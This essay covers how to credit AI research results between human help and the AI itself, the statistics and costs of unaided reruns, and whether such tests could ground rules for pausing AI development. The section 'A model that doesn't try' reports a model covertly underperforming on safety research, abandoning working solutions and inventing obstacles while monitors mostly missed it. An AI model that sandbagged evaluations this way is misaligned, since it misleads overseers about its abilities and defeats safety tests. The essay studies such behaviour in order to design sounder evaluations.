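Removing the framing lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.1, so the framing seems to have contributed 0.7. Removing the hint instead lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2, so the hint seems to have contributed 0.6. These contributions add up to 1.3, but the two inputs together raised the rate by only 0.8. The sum is too large because 0.5 of that increase occurs only when both inputs are present, and each removal counts it in full. Starting with neither input and adding each on its own has the opposite problem. The framing raises the rate by 0.2 and the hint by 0.1,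 which leaves 0.5 unexplained.

Removing one input at a time understates the inputs' value when either would be enough on its own. If the rate were 0.8 with the framing, with the hint or with both, removing either one from a run that had both would leave the rate at 0.8, and both would seem worthless. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this failure in teams of AI agents where every agent has an identical copy, so removing any one agent makes no difference because its copy does the same work.

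The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out such joint gains in 1953. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average rise in the success rate at the moment it is added, taken over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $v(S)$ is the success rate when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs come before input $i$. With two inputs there are two orders. The framing adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, which averages 0.45. The hint adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which averages 0.35. The two averages sum to 0.8, the total gain from adding both inputs.

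To calculate exact Shapley values, testers need the success rate for every combination of inputs, which takes a full factorial design with $2^n$ conditions for $n$ inputs. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) introduced a benchmark that uses this design for parts of an agent such as planning and reflection. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five such parts with a small Llama model. On a question-answering test, the Shapley value was 0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning, so adding planning lowered the score on average.

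In Liu's results, adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger Llama model's from 0.369 to 0.441, so a Shapley value measured on one model may have the wrong sign for another. But a formula that added up the separate effects explained 92% of the variation between the small model's 32 scores. Where effects nearly add up like that, removing one part at a time would not have been very misleading.

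Each additional input doubles the number of conditions. The eight inputs OpenAI described for its Navier–Stokes proof would require 256 conditions, and running each once at about $6.5 million would cost about $1.7 billion. Five inputs to a First Proof problem would require 32 conditions, and running each once with GPT-6 Astra at about $4 per attempt would cost about $130. When runs are expensive, testers can combine inputs into two or three groups, such as everything people did before the run and everything they did during it, or estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

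A full factorial also identifies inputs that look useless only because something else is missing. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) replaces one part of an AI system at a time with an ideal version. If performance improves, that part was a bottleneck. If nothing changes, the result counts as "unresolved", because a later part may not have used the better input. Testers should also count a hint that makes no difference as unresolved until they have tried it with the other inputs.

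### Necessary, sufficient, or just first

Shapley values don't answer the question people usually ask about an AI discovery, which is whether the AI would have got there anyway. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this question a precise form in 1999. The probability of necessity applies to a run that had the hint and succeeded, and it is the chance that the run would have failed without the hint. The probability of sufficiency applies to a run that lacked the hint and failed, and it is the chance that the hint would have made it succeed. Nobody can observe either directly, because no run happens both with and without the hint. But if testers assign the hint at random, and it never turns a success into a failure, the success rates $p_1$ with the hint and $p_0$ without it are enough:

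$$\text{necessity}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

In the example without framing, the hint raises the success rate from 0 to 0.1. Its probability of necessity is 1, since no run succeeds without it, but its probability of sufficiency is only 0.1. With the framing, both probabilities are 0.75. Hints sometimes prevent a success, as happened with the speedrunning agents, and the formulas then give only minimum values.

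A system can also reach a result by using a hint it didn't need. Philosophers call this preemption, and David Lewis discussed it in the 1970s. In the usual example, two children throw stones at a bottle, and one stone breaks it just before the other would have. The first stone caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

The same could have happened with OpenAI's list of approaches. Perhaps one agent tried flows because they were on the list, but another would have tried them 20 minutes later anyway. Reruns without the list would then succeed just as often, correctly showing that the AI didn't need it, even though the original proof drew on it. Reruns are the better evidence of what the AI can do alone, but to decide who deserves credit for this particular proof, somebody has to read the log of the original run and see where the idea came from.

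*Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (2026) gives a different proof of the conjecture, which its author reached in the same week as OpenAI by writing a four-stage strategy and giving it to Codex. So mathematicians would probably have had a proof that July even if OpenAI had never run its prompt. This is not evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed the prompt, because the other proof began with a person's strategy and so had more human help.

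The table gives each measure's result for the example with framing and a hint. The last two rows assume that the other input is present.

| Measure | What it answers | Framing | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the full set | How far does the success rate fall without it? | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Add to nothing | How much does it achieve alone? | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | What is its share of the total gain, averaged over all orders? | 0.45 | 0.35 |
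| Probability of necessity | Would a successful run have failed without it? | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Probability of sufficiency | Would a failed run have succeeded with it? | 0.78 | 0.75 |

### Should anyone divide the credit at all?

Some people would object that the Shapley row has no real meaning. The biologist Richard Lewontin made this argument in 1974 about dividing human traits between genes and environment. We can count each person's bricks when two people lay bricks for a wall, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each of them built. In the example, 0.5 of the 0.8 appears only when framing and hint are both present, and the Shapley value splits that part equally by convention.

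Shapley proved that his rule is the only one whose shares add up to the total, are equal for interchangeable inputs, are zero for an input that never changes anything, and, when two tests are combined, equal the sum of the shares from each. That is a good reason to use it when people have to divide something, such as prize money. But the theorem assumes a given list of inputs, and there is no natural way to divide human help into such a list.

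Suppose the hint consists of two sentences, each useless without the other. If testers count them as two inputs instead of one, the framing's Shapley value falls from 0.45 to 0.37, and the two sentences' combined value rises from 0.35 to 0.43. The hint now has a higher value than the framing, although the system, the prompt and every success rate are unchanged.

This seems a strong reason to publish the success rates themselves and let readers calculate shares of the credit if they want them. To judge whether the AI could have managed without either input, readers need only the success rate with neither, which is zero in this example however anyone divides the credit.

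## How many unaided runs are needed, and what do they cost?

Testers can't measure a success rate with one run. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra several attempts at the same open problems. It solved one problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. A tester who tried each of these problems only once might well have seen only failures.

A single run narrows down the success rate very little. If it succeeds, testers can fairly safely dismiss rates below 5%, because a run would then have been very likely to fail, but any rate from 5% to 100% remains plausible. By the same reasoning, any rate from 0% to 95% remains plausible after one failure.

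### What a series of failures rules out

If the success rate per run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation $3/n$ holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 failures, the success rate is probably below 3%. After ten failures, it could still be as high as 26%, or about one run in four (the approximation gives 30%).

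The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one success, a system with a true success rate of 5% needs 59 runs, and one with a rate of 1% needs 299. If a run costs $300, the totals are $17,700 and $89,700. Even a 1% success rate can matter in practice, because a company that can run 299 copies of a system at once and check the proofs by machine will get the result 95% of the time.

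An ablation compares two success rates, so the number of runs depends mainly on how far apart they are. If a hint turns near-certain failure into near-certain success, four runs with it and four without are enough. Had the hint made no difference, and had four of the eight runs succeeded anyway, the chance that those four were exactly the ones with the hint would be 1 in 70. For smaller differences, a standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

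$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates with and without the hint. This gives testers an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Telling 60% from 30% takes about 40 runs of each kind, or $24,000 at $300 a run. Telling 10% from 5% takes about 430 of each, or $258,000. With ten runs of each, as in the comparison of basic and full proof-search agents, even five successes against one could be luck.

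### Success in several tries, and the price of a success

People who can afford several runs may care less about the rate per run than about the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which AI researchers call pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ test runs succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success. Suppose two of 20 runs succeeded and $k$ is 5. There are 15,504 ways to pick five of the 20 runs, and 8,568 of them include neither success, so pass@5 is $1-8{,}568/15{,}504$, or about 0.45. Assuming a 10% success rate and calculating $1-0.9^5$ gives 0.41, but this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

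Even the better estimate is rough, because two successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 32%, which puts pass@5 between about 6% and 85%. Pass@5 is also useful only if a person or program can recognise which of the five outputs is correct.

The expected cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate per run:

$$\text{expected cost per success}=\frac{\text{average cost per run}}{p}.$$

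At $300 a run, the average cost of reaching a first success is $6,000 for a system that succeeds 5% of the time and $30,000 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. These figures are about a third of the earlier ones because they are averages, and unlucky testers will pay much more. The average cost per run has to include failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones because they continue until the budget runs out.

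### A test with a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős is a good template for an unaided test. Each AI model gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture and no network access. It has to produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Bloom chose the conjectures from those still open in August 2026, picking ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

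Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each.

Adamczewski and Bloom had trouble holding the budget fixed because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. They charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones, so Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. After recalculating the costs, they stopped counting a third success, the disproof of a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, because at $405 it was over budget. They couldn't correct the budget figures Astra was given during the run. When it had spent $300, its budget tool still showed $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown that the budget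 was gone.

The scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. By the calculation above, a model that fails on all 68 conjectures could have an average success rate of about 4%, which is higher than Astra's score. The repeat attempts are more informative. This table covers every conjecture that Astra solved in any attempt. Some attempts used larger budgets or a different agent setup.

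| Subject of the conjecture | Solved, any budget | Solved for $300 or less | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| Graphs that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | $363 |
| How many edges a graph can have | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | $617 |

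Astra's first success on the two-colouring conjecture is the reason for examining its success rate, so that success shouldn't count as evidence that the rate is high. Astra's other five attempts also succeeded, which puts its rate above about 55%. If the other four models had a 55% success rate too, the chance of all four failing would be only about 4%. Astra is therefore very likely better than them, at least on this conjecture.

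A 3% score could mean that Astra has a 3% chance on every conjecture, or that it can reliably solve two and has no chance on the rest. One attempt at each can't distinguish these cases. Repeated attempts suggest something closer to the second, although three of the conjectures had intermediate success rates. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. Its average success rate on these is probably below 2%. But three failures on a single conjecture are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% on that one, so the same model may solve a few of the 56 if given a few more attempts.

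Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by 3% and get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. That is an average over the whole list, not the cost of any particular problem. Astra's six solutions to the two-colouring conjecture cost $159 each on average, but for most of the list it has so far found no solution, however much was spent. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved.

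Running every problem several times would help. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate collection of open problems on which each model gets four runs of up to a million output tokens. Four runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one success on a problem that the model solves half the time, but only a 34% chance on one that it solves a tenth of the time.

Requiring a formal proof makes the test harder than solving the mathematics alone. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised in Lean. Some of Astra's 66 failures might have been correct ideas that it lacked the resources to formalise, so its 3% success rate is best read as a minimum.

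By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, including the five that Astra had solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month. None of the models tested could have learned these solutions in training, but later ones could. Testers will have to drop the solved conjectures for a fair comparison, which leaves 51 and makes each score less precise.

### OpenAI's 372 results

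OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 seems to involve much less human help than its Navier–Stokes proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), quoting Scientific American, reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, writes "most" instead of "almost all". Either way, people apparently gave no feedback during the typical run, so any hints would have to be in the prompt.

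This time OpenAI also published a denominator. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on 9.3% of them. The percentage depends on what counts as a result:

| What counts | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any claimed result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

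Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000 for a successful run. If failed runs cost about the same and each problem got one run, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. The upper end is close to the $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős.

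With the denominator, which OpenAI's August announcement omitted, readers can see that the model failed on about nine out of ten problems. Because the list has 4,000 problems, mathematicians probably didn't prepare each one carefully by hand.

But the denominator is the number of problems, which doesn't give a success rate per run without the number of runs. If OpenAI ran each problem once, the average rate per run was 9.3%. If it ran each problem ten times and counted it as solved when any run succeeded, a rate of 1% per run would have produced about as many results. "A single prompt" describes how a successful run started and doesn't rule out other runs on the same problem.

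OpenAI disclosed the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for each. Even if OpenAI had picked those ten at random and none of their prompts contained a hint, up to 26% of the other prompts could contain one. Readers also need the prompts to judge the framing.

The average is a poor guide to the most important results. OpenAI's proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours of computing. It may also have needed more human help.

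The release also doesn't include a comparison with aided runs. Its problems would be a good place to start one because the runs were short. Running one of them 20 times with a hint and 20 times without would cost between $4,000 and $40,000. OpenAI would have to do the runs for now, but it says it is working towards releasing the model.

### Who can afford to repeat a run?

A convincing negative result costs anywhere from a few hundred dollars to well over a billion. The table shows what 59 and 299 runs would cost for four kinds of research. The cryptography figure comes from Willison, who reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when Claude found weaknesses in cryptographic methods earlier in 2026.

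| Task | One run | 59 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A First Proof problem with GPT-6 Astra | $3.60 | $212 | $1,076 |
| A FrontierMath Erdős conjecture | $300 | $17,700 | $89,700 |
| Anthropic's cryptography search | $100,000 | $5.9 million | $29.9 million |
| Navier–Stokes | $6.5 million | $384 million | $1.9 billion |

A university group could pay for the runs in the first two rows. Only a large AI company or a government could pay for those in the last row, and a company would be paying to find out whether its own announcement had overstated what its AI did alone. Even five Navier–Stokes runs would cost over $30 million, and if all five failed, the success rate could still be as high as 45%.

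First Proof warns that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics, because spending more money clearly gives better results than a single attempt by GPT-6 Astra. But between the second and third batches, the cost of running ProofCouncil on all ten problems fell from $3,200 to $1,888, and the cost of running OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36, while both scores rose.

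One ProofCouncil run cost as much as about 52 Astra attempts at every problem, which would have left people with 520 proofs to grade. Thirty experts met for two days in October to grade just one attempt at each problem from each of five systems. For proofs in ordinary prose, referees' time will probably limit the number of runs before computing costs do.

Falling prices will help tests of future discoveries more than reruns of old ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to work like the Navier–Stokes proof, a run would cost $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two. But much of the saving comes from switching to newer models, and an ablation has to use the original one. A newer model would also probably have been trained on the proof. The September model will get cheaper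 to run as hardware improves, but much more slowly.

### Cheaper designs

Testers can save a lot of money by stopping early, provided they fix the rule in advance. If they only want to know whether an unaided system can reach the result at all, they can stop at the first success, with a maximum of 59 runs. If the system's true success rate is 20%, they will need five runs on average, and at 5% about 19. They pay for all 59 only if the system keeps failing. Without a fixed maximum, testers can keep going until they get a success they want, or give up after three runs if they want a failure.

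Stopping at the first success distorts the estimate of the rate. At a true rate of 20%, testers who divided one success by the number of runs would report about 40% on average, because a lucky first run ends the test with a score of 100%. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a remedy in 1945. Testers continue until they have a fixed number of successes, $r$, and if the last one comes on run $N$, they estimate the rate as

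$$\hat p=\frac{r-1}{N-1}.$$

If the third success comes on the 21st run, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. The method requires at least two successes, so it works better when runs are cheap.

Cutting each run short is riskier. On the two-colouring conjecture, a limit of $100 instead of $300 would have left Astra with two successes in six attempts, assuming it worked the same way with less money. Each success would have cost $266 on average instead of $159, because four attempts would have used their full $100 without succeeding.

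Testers could also try the same human input on a smaller version of the problem. For Navier–Stokes, the obvious candidate is the Euler problem, which took OpenAI roughly a hundredth as much work, judging by the number of agents and hours. At about $65,000 a run, 20 runs with assigned directions and 20 without would cost $2.6 million, less than half the price of one full rerun, and would be enough to detect a large effect. But the smaller problem may be too easy. If the system solved it every time in both conditions, testers would learn nothing about whether the directions matter on the harder one. A few trial runs would show whether the smaller problem is suitably difficult.

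Testers could also restart the original run partway through. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could restore the agents' notes and files from just before its staff merged the groups' ideas. Some runs would then continue with the staff's follow-up prompts and others without them. Each run would cost only as much as the remaining work, and all would start from the same position, so early luck couldn't affect the comparison.

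Splitting a run can also make rare successes much cheaper to study. Suppose 10% of unaided runs reach the halfway point and 10% of those finish, so 1% succeed overall. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success then takes 299 full runs. Testing each half separately takes 29 half-length runs per stage for a 95% chance of at least one success at that stage, for the same total cost as 29 full runs.

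The second half has to start from a point that an unaided run reached. The halfway point of OpenAI's original run already includes the effects of the assigned directions and the Euler solution, so restarting from it can measure only what people added afterwards. A single midpoint may also be unusually promising, so restarting from several would be safer. All of this depends on OpenAI having saved the agents' files and the exact model version each time its staff stepped in.

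## Could a rule for pausing AI development rest on such tests?

An AI that could do AI research without people could help build its successor, which might do the same research faster. Several proposals would slow or stop development around that point, so governments may need a way to tell when AI has reached it. The obvious test seems to be to remove the people and see whether the research continues.

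In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides' office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to the statement. The bill would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models. Such tracking would be close to measuring unaided research, but someone would still have to decide what measurement justifies a pause.

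The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. No test result would trigger that pause, though tests could matter in the regulator's later reviews of models. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined in the summary as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that could do AI research unaided, but little else, would not clearly meet either part of the definition. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits, but the definition doesn't make clear whether unaided research is one of them.

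### What the companies' thresholds require

Three leading developers already have written thresholds for AI research, each with one condition about replacing researchers and another about the pace of progress. The current documents are the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its framework as still the foundation of its approach.

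| Company | Replacing researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at costs within a factor of five | Capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of AI |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
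| Google DeepMind | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat either condition as enough, while Google has a separate level for each. So all three count acceleration even if people are heavily involved. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which measures aided work. It applies to a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

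The conditions about replacing researchers are the closest to an unaided test, but they require much more than reproducing one result. Research staff also choose the problems, judge partial results and decide which lines of work to drop. An unaided run on a problem someone else chose doesn't test whether the AI can choose problems itself.

The cost limits also matter because a model can be competitive without succeeding often. Suppose a result costs $50,000 in researchers' time, and a run costs $5,000. At a success rate of 2% per run, each success would cost $250,000 on average, five times as much as the researchers' time. Such a model could still be cheap enough by Anthropic's standard, provided that picking out the successes costs very little.

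Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' progress in one. If ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81. The company compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

In July Anthropic decided that AI would not cross its threshold by only keeping progress steady as the easy improvements ran out. If progress would otherwise have slowed by half, an ablation that removed the AI would show that it had doubled the pace. But Anthropic wants to detect progress that keeps getting faster, and concedes that this has been hard to put into a testable form.

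Anthropic has now declared its threshold met without using an unaided test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company bases this decision on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models have done. In a system card dated 9 November, Anthropic says its newest model doesn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

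The decision also didn't automatically stop anything. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the February 2026 rewrite, the company promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google requires deployment safeguards before outside release and risky internal use, but not before further development.

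OpenAI's Critical level is the closest thing to a pause rule. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define the safeguards or give a criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from AI with today's narrower superhuman abilities.

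### False alarms and misses

A false alarm would pause development even though the model can't do the research alone. Leakage can cause one, and so can a hint the testers overlooked, such as a revealing choice of definitions in the prompt. In a miss, the model can do the research but the test doesn't show it. The testers may have made too few runs or used a poor scaffold, or the model may not have tried.

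Take a model with a success rate of 2% per run on some research task. The chance that it fails in all of 20 independent runs is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67,$$

so two times out of three the testers would see nothing. A company that ran the same model 10,000 times would get about 200 successes. That scale is realistic, given that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on Navier–Stokes. The successes would be most useful in work that software can score, such as speeding up a training run. If people had to find 200 good ideas among 10,000 proposals, the model would be much less of a threat to their role.

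Changing a rule to reduce one error usually increases the other. Suppose testers run each of ten tasks 20 times, and every task has a 5% chance of an unnoticed leak that guarantees success. The false-alarm column below is for a model that can't solve any of the tasks without a leak. The other column is for a model with a 2% success rate on every task and no leaks.

| Development pauses if the model succeeds on | False alarms | Misses |
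|---|---|---|
| at least one of ten tasks | 40% | 2% |
| at least two of ten tasks | 9% | 11% |
| at least one of ten, then at least one of ten new tasks | 16% | 3% |

The retest is a good compromise, but it uses up twice as many withheld results, which are scarce. Testers could save some of them by searching the training data and the log for signs of the answer before retesting a success.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than a miss. Testers can end a mistaken pause when they find the leak that caused it, but a miss may go unnoticed until the company has used the model at scale. It would therefore be reasonable to accept more false alarms than misses, especially if an alarm led to a closer investigation before any pause.

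A better scaffold makes a test less likely to miss what a model can do, and the effect can be large. One change of software raised the number of algebra problems Claude Opus 4.8 solved from 63 to 83 out of 100. Google relies partly on evidence that avoids this difficulty. It doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research, so it may use how much a model speeds up its own research, alongside formal tests, to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. Google's researchers have strong reasons to get the most out of the model, and outside testers would have to match their effort.

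### A model that doesn't try

Better software and more runs don't help if the model is holding back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when framed as capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable.

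Since the tasks were matched, Astra could presumably have done equally well on both. Testers using only the safety framing would have recorded a score more than a third too low. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a test that measures one model fairly may not do so for the next.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. Open refusals would also be much easier to handle, because testers could record them separately from failures.

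A test of whether AI can automate AI research is itself safety work, and a model that recognised this might respond the same way as in OpenAI's experiment, though that experiment did not involve a test that could trigger a pause. Testers should describe each task in several ways and treat the best success rate as a minimum for the model's ability. This takes many runs, since telling a 10% success rate from a 16% one would take about 490 runs per description by the usual formula. The method also would not detect a model that held back under every description. A log with no sign of the behaviour is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

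AI's ability to do research may be getting harder to establish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

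A pause rule should therefore not treat an AI's failure on such a test as proof that it lacks the ability. The rule could instead require the developer to show that the ability is absent. Anthropic and OpenAI have set precedents for this. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, but it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and published a report on sabotage risks anyway. OpenAI later applied its own framework to a newer model's hacking abilities and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under such a standard, restrictions would stay in place if a test was weak, so developers would have a good reason to pay for strong tests.

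### Is unaided work the right condition?

Some people would object that a test without any human input measures the wrong thing. If a model needs a few minutes of guidance to complete a study that would take a person weeks, it could speed up research enormously and still have an unaided success rate of zero.

A simple calculation shows how far this objection goes. Let $h$ be the share of a study's original working time that still needs a person, and suppose AI does the rest $s$ times as fast as people did. The whole study then speeds up by

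$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}.$$

Suppose a study used to take 100 hours and a person now has to supply only 15 minutes of guidance, so $h=0.0025$.

| Speed of AI on its part | Speed-up with 15 minutes of guidance | Speed-up with no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 80 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 286 times | 1,000 times |

If AI works at ten times human speed, the guidance hardly reduces the speed-up. At 1,000 times, it removes more than two-thirds of the possible gain, and the speed-up could never pass 400 however fast the AI became. The main reason to care about unaided work is that it removes this limit. The delay before a person replies can reduce the speed-up more than the guidance itself. If AI works 100 times as fast but has to wait 12 hours for someone to come back to the office, the speed-up falls from 80 times to under eight. A company could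 shorten the wait with night shifts. It could also run many studies at once, but each would still take as long. Experiments also need computing time, which would limit both aided and unaided research.

Current speed-ups are far below the level at which 15 minutes would matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside study so far. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. People still do much of the work, so this acceleration would not have triggered a rule that applied only once AI could do research unaided.

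But acceleration is hard to measure precisely enough for a legal trigger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on METR's main benchmark measure, Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so these figures can't establish whether the company has crossed it.

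People who have studied the evidence also disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from its models was low then. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report imply a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as reading the later assessment to mean that Anthropic now had.

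The 80% is also a judgement, because nobody reran Anthropic's research without AI. The company could run a small version of that ablation by withholding AI from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks, though this would slow its own work. Acceleration can also go unnoticed at first, and Anthropic has told investors that it previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

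Acceleration still seems the better main condition for a pause, because it is closer to the harm people want to prevent. Unaided tests would be more useful as an early warning, especially if testers measured how much help a model needs, not only whether it needs any. They could vary the guidance and report how many minutes of expert help a model needs to reach a 50% success rate on a fixed kind of task. If that figure fell from three hours to ten minutes in half a year, a regulator would have reason to act before it reached zero.

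### Who should run the test?

A developer announcing a discovery looks better if its AI worked alone. But if a finding that the AI worked alone could halt its development, the developer would benefit from emphasising how much its staff had helped. The developer therefore shouldn't choose the tasks, decide how many runs to make or judge the results.

Outside evaluators test AI self-improvement less than they test other risks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, similarly finds that the policy relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

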